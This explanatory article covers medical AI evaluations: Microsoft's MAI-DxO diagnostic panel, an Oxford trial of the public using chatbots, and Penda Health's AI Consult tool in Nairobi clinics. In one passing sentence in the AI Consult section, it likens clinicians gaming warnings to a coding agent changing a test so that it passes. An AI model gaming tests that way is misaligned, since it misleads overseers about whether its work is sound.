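In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model identified a toxic reaction to antibiotics as a possible cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model raised early on the possibility that the patient had swallowed something in the hospital. Its question about hand sanitiser led the patient to admit drinking some, and a blood test confirmed it, at a total cost of $795.

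### The same model with and without the panel

The table compares o3 alone with three versions of MAI-DxO that also used o3. The costs are estimates for tests and doctor's visits at US prices. Running the model added only about 15 cents per case. The last column is the cost per case divided by the share of correct diagnoses.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
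|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | $5,800 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |

For o3, the main benefit of the panel was lower cost. The version with a budget was about as accurate as o3 alone at less than a third of the cost. Without a budget, the panel's 3.3-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant, but combining several panels produced a larger gain that was significant.

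Combining panels cost $4,788 more per case than the budget version and got 5.6 more cases right out of every hundred, or about $85,500 for each additional correct diagnosis. That may be worth paying to identify a curable cancer, but not if the correct diagnosis wouldn't change the treatment.

The panel raised the accuracy of models from several companies by 11 points on average, and weaker models gained the most. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases hidden until they had finished designing the system. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training had ended, and the system did about as well on them as on the earlier ones, so memorised answers can't explain the results.

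### The results in *Science*

On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a larger version of the study in *Science*. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the journal's hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of records from a US emergency department.

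In *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) gives results for some of the models with and without the panel.

| Model and cases | Alone | With MAI-DxO | Effect on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hard cases | 46.4% | Almost 69% | Not given |
| GPT-5, hard cases | 78.9% | About 83% | About $3,000 lower, from $8,400 |
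| GPT-5.5, hard cases | 72% | Almost 87% | Slightly lower |
| GPT-5.5, emergency cases | About 85% | About 85% | Similar |

On the emergency cases, the panel made little or no difference to accuracy or cost with either GPT-5 or GPT-5.5. The lead over physicians on those cases therefore comes almost entirely from the model. A hospital wanting help with everyday emergencies might do just as well with a simple prompt as with the panel.

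On the hard cases, though, GPT-5.5 did worse alone than the older GPT-5 and gained almost four times as much from the panel. As on GAIA and ARC-AGI-3, a strong model could still depend heavily on its scaffold. The gain came at a slightly lower cost, so the panel probably helped GPT-5.5 choose better tests rather than more of them. Microsoft's researchers expect such gains to shrink as models approach the highest possible score, but GPT-5.5 alone was still well short of it.

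Microsoft also said that MAI-DxO reduced costs to between a half and a third, but news reports disagree about what they were compared with. IT之家 compares them with the physicians' costs, while the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, compares them with those of existing systems. The 2025 results fit the second reading better, because the budget version cost 31% as much as o3 alone but 81% as much as the physicians.

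### How the physicians worked

The 2025 study recruited 21 physicians from the US and the UK with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions and test orders into the same chat interface that the models used, with no time limit. On average, each physician completed 36 cases and spent about 12 minutes on each.

The physicians couldn't use search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information, because the cases are published online and a search might have found the answer. They also had no colleagues to ask. In practice, a generalist would refer many of these patients to a specialist, but neither the 2025 nor the 2026 comparison included any specialists. The best of the 21 physicians got 41% right, twice the average.

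In the 2026 study, physicians without reference materials scored 22%, according to 박, and those with textbooks and internet search scored 36%. These restrictions therefore made a 14-point difference, about as much as GPT-5.5 gained from MAI-DxO. People also perform better with a good scaffold, and a hospital gives its doctors much more than a textbook and a search engine.

Even with that caveat, the 47-point gap on the hard cases is too large to attribute to the absence of colleagues alone without evidence. The physicians also scored only 47% on emergency cases, which is low for work that generalists do regularly. But the study compared physicians with the AI, while a hospital would more likely have physicians use it. They might catch its mistakes or reject its correct advice.

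The hard cases can't be used to measure how often the system would raise a false alarm either, because every patient in them was seriously ill or had an unusual condition. When a disease is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones, just as they can when a model searches mostly sound code for flaws. Each false alarm could lead to a scan, a hospital stay or a risky procedure. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the false alarm rate.

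### Chatbots in the hands of the public

MAI-DxO's gatekeeper answers every clear question accurately and in medical language. Real patients forget things, leave out symptoms that seem unimportant and misunderstand the answers they get. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), by Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment that measured how much these problems matter.

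Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, from a set of ten, about someone who falls ill at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

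| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No significant difference from people using a model |

People with a chatbot were therefore worse than people without one at naming a relevant condition, and no better at deciding what to do. A company that tested only the models would have expected the chatbot to help with both.

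The transcripts show that participants often told the model too little, and that many then failed to use what it told them. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the opening message contained only part of the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of conversations, about 25 percentage points below the 94.9% they achieved when given the whole scenario. Participants named a relevant condition in their own answers less often than the models did, by at least another 35 points.

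Participants had some reason to be unsure. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only about a third of the suggestions were relevant. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, which is an emergency. One received advice from the model to lie down in a dark room, and the other to get emergency care.

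Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients got better results than the human participants, and their results poorly predicted where people would have trouble. The same problem could affect any test in which a model stands in for a patient, including Microsoft's, though Microsoft's gatekeeper is meant to supply facts about a case rather than imitate a confused patient.

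All three chatbots date from 2024, and current models are far more capable. But more medical knowledge could have added only about five points to the 94.9%. The much larger losses came from the conversation, so a newer model would have to ask better questions and explain its answer more clearly. MAI-DxO shows that a scaffold can make a model ask questions before it answers. Microsoft tested this in a simulation with a cooperative gatekeeper, which can't show whether it would help the public as much.

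The participants also weren't ill. Someone with a real headache can notice and report details that a written scenario leaves out, and has a much stronger reason to follow good advice. But a frightened or confused patient might do worse than a healthy volunteer.

### A reviewer for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health is a social enterprise that runs primary and urgent care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes its earlier attempts at computerised advice. Penda first built reminders for some common conditions into its medical records, but fixed rules couldn't cover the variety of patients its clinicians see. An early tool that used a language model led to some improvements in care. Penda concluded that the next version had to intervene at key decisions without producing so many warnings that clinicians would ignore them.

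AI Consult runs in the background while a clinician fills in the patient's record. At set points in the visit, it sends the notes to GPT-4o, which looks for mistakes. A green signal means it found no problem, and a yellow one marks advice that the clinician may read. A red signal marks a possible danger, and the clinician has to look at the explanation. In a hypothetical case, a clinician diagnoses a cold in a child with a fever but hasn't recorded the child's breathing rate. The clinician might see a red signal with an explanation that pneumonia is still possible, and would then decide whether to examine the child again.

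This design avoids both losses that Bean and colleagues found, because trained people describe the patient, in notes the clinic needs anyway, and judge the advice.

Penda and OpenAI compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in 2025. Then 108 independent physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 visits for errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult |
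|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% |

The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The drop in diagnostic errors, 5.5 percentage points, was 16% of the original rate, which implies that about 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error and about 29% of visits with it did. Penda estimates that using AI Consult everywhere would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

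The reviewing physicians saw only the written record. AI Consult also points out gaps in the notes, so some of the improvement may be in the paperwork, especially for history-taking. A clinician who asked about allergies but forgot to record the answer would look careless to the reviewers unless the tool prompted them to add it. Better notes still help the next clinician, but they may not change the patient's treatment. OpenAI helped run this study of a tool that uses its own model, so it is important that the reviewers were independent.

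### Getting clinicians to use it

AI Consult made little difference in the early weeks. The final signal was still red in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as for clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. Penda then put much more effort into introducing the tool. Colleagues who liked it showed others how to use it, managers tracked how clinicians responded to the warnings and coached those who tended to ignore them, and the company recognised those who used it well. The share of visits that ended in red fell to about 20%.

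The underlying model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the workflow. Coaching may not account for all of the improvement, because clinicians would probably have become more familiar with the tool anyway. Penda could have separated the two effects by introducing the coaching at some clinics first.

The share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from about 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, which suggests that they learned from the warnings and avoided some mistakes before the tool flagged them. But if managers reward clinicians for ending visits without a red signal, some may change the notes just to clear it, much as a coding agent can change a test to make it pass. A reviewer would need to see more than the notes to detect this.

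The effect on patients' health is much less certain. When Penda contacted patients after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinician had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true drop of that size, researchers would need answers from more than 48,000 patients, split evenly between the two groups, and more still because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The study had fewer than 40,000 visits. Its result is therefore compatible with a useful benefit or with none.

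Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, which makes benefits to patients hard to detect. If AI Consult stops a clinician from misdiagnosing a cold, the patient will usually feel better within a week either way. A study of patients with more serious illnesses could detect an effect with fewer people, but its results would be less applicable to an ordinary clinic. Penda planned a randomised trial with PATH, a health non-profit, to measure patient outcomes more directly.

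### From a right answer to a healthier patient

The results can't go on one scale, because each study measured a different step between a model's answer and a patient's health.

| Study | Who decided | What the researchers measured | What they left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO, 2025 and 2026 | The AI or a physician working alone | Diagnoses and estimated costs in simulated cases | Physicians using the AI, treatment and health |
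| Bean and colleagues | A member of the public | Conditions named and actions chosen in written scenarios | What people do when they are ill |
| Penda Health | A clinician with AI advice | Errors in the records of real visits, and how patients felt afterwards | A reliable estimate of the effect on health |

An invented example shows why the steps matter. Suppose an AI gives the right diagnosis to 80% of patients whose doctors would otherwise miss it. Doctors accept the right advice 70% of the time, 90% of the patients whose doctors accept it get the treatment, and the treatment helps 60% of them. The AI then helps 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 30% of the patients. A better model that diagnoses 85% correctly raises this to 32%. If doctors also accept the right advice 85% of the time, it reaches 39%. Training doctors would therefore help more patients than the new model, provided that they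 don't also accept wrong advice more often.

Several hospital studies in 2026 have tested AI in conditions closer to real patient care. In April, researchers reported that an AI model had done better than doctors at diagnosing patients in a real-world test. The model worked from text alone, whereas clinicians also interpret images, sounds and a patient's behaviour (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, called the technology "possibly ready for prime time", but he considers it an open question how hospitals can fit it into their work so that care improves.

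In October, Google published a study in *The Lancet* of AMIE, its conversational system for diagnosis. AMIE talked with patients during real visits at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston while physicians supervised live, according to Сизов. Unlike the system in Microsoft's simulation, which gets its information from a gatekeeper, AMIE had to get it from patients.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft is preparing its own study with Beth Israel in emergency and urgent care. Patients will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will then compare its recommendations with the physicians'.

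This is a sensible way to begin, because a wrong recommendation is unlikely to harm anyone if usual care continues unchanged. But because care doesn't change, the study can't show whether MAI-DxO makes patients healthier. Where the system and the physicians disagree, researchers will also need later tests or specialists to determine which was right. To measure the effect on health, a hospital would have to randomly choose which physicians see the recommendations and follow both groups' patients long enough to compare their health.
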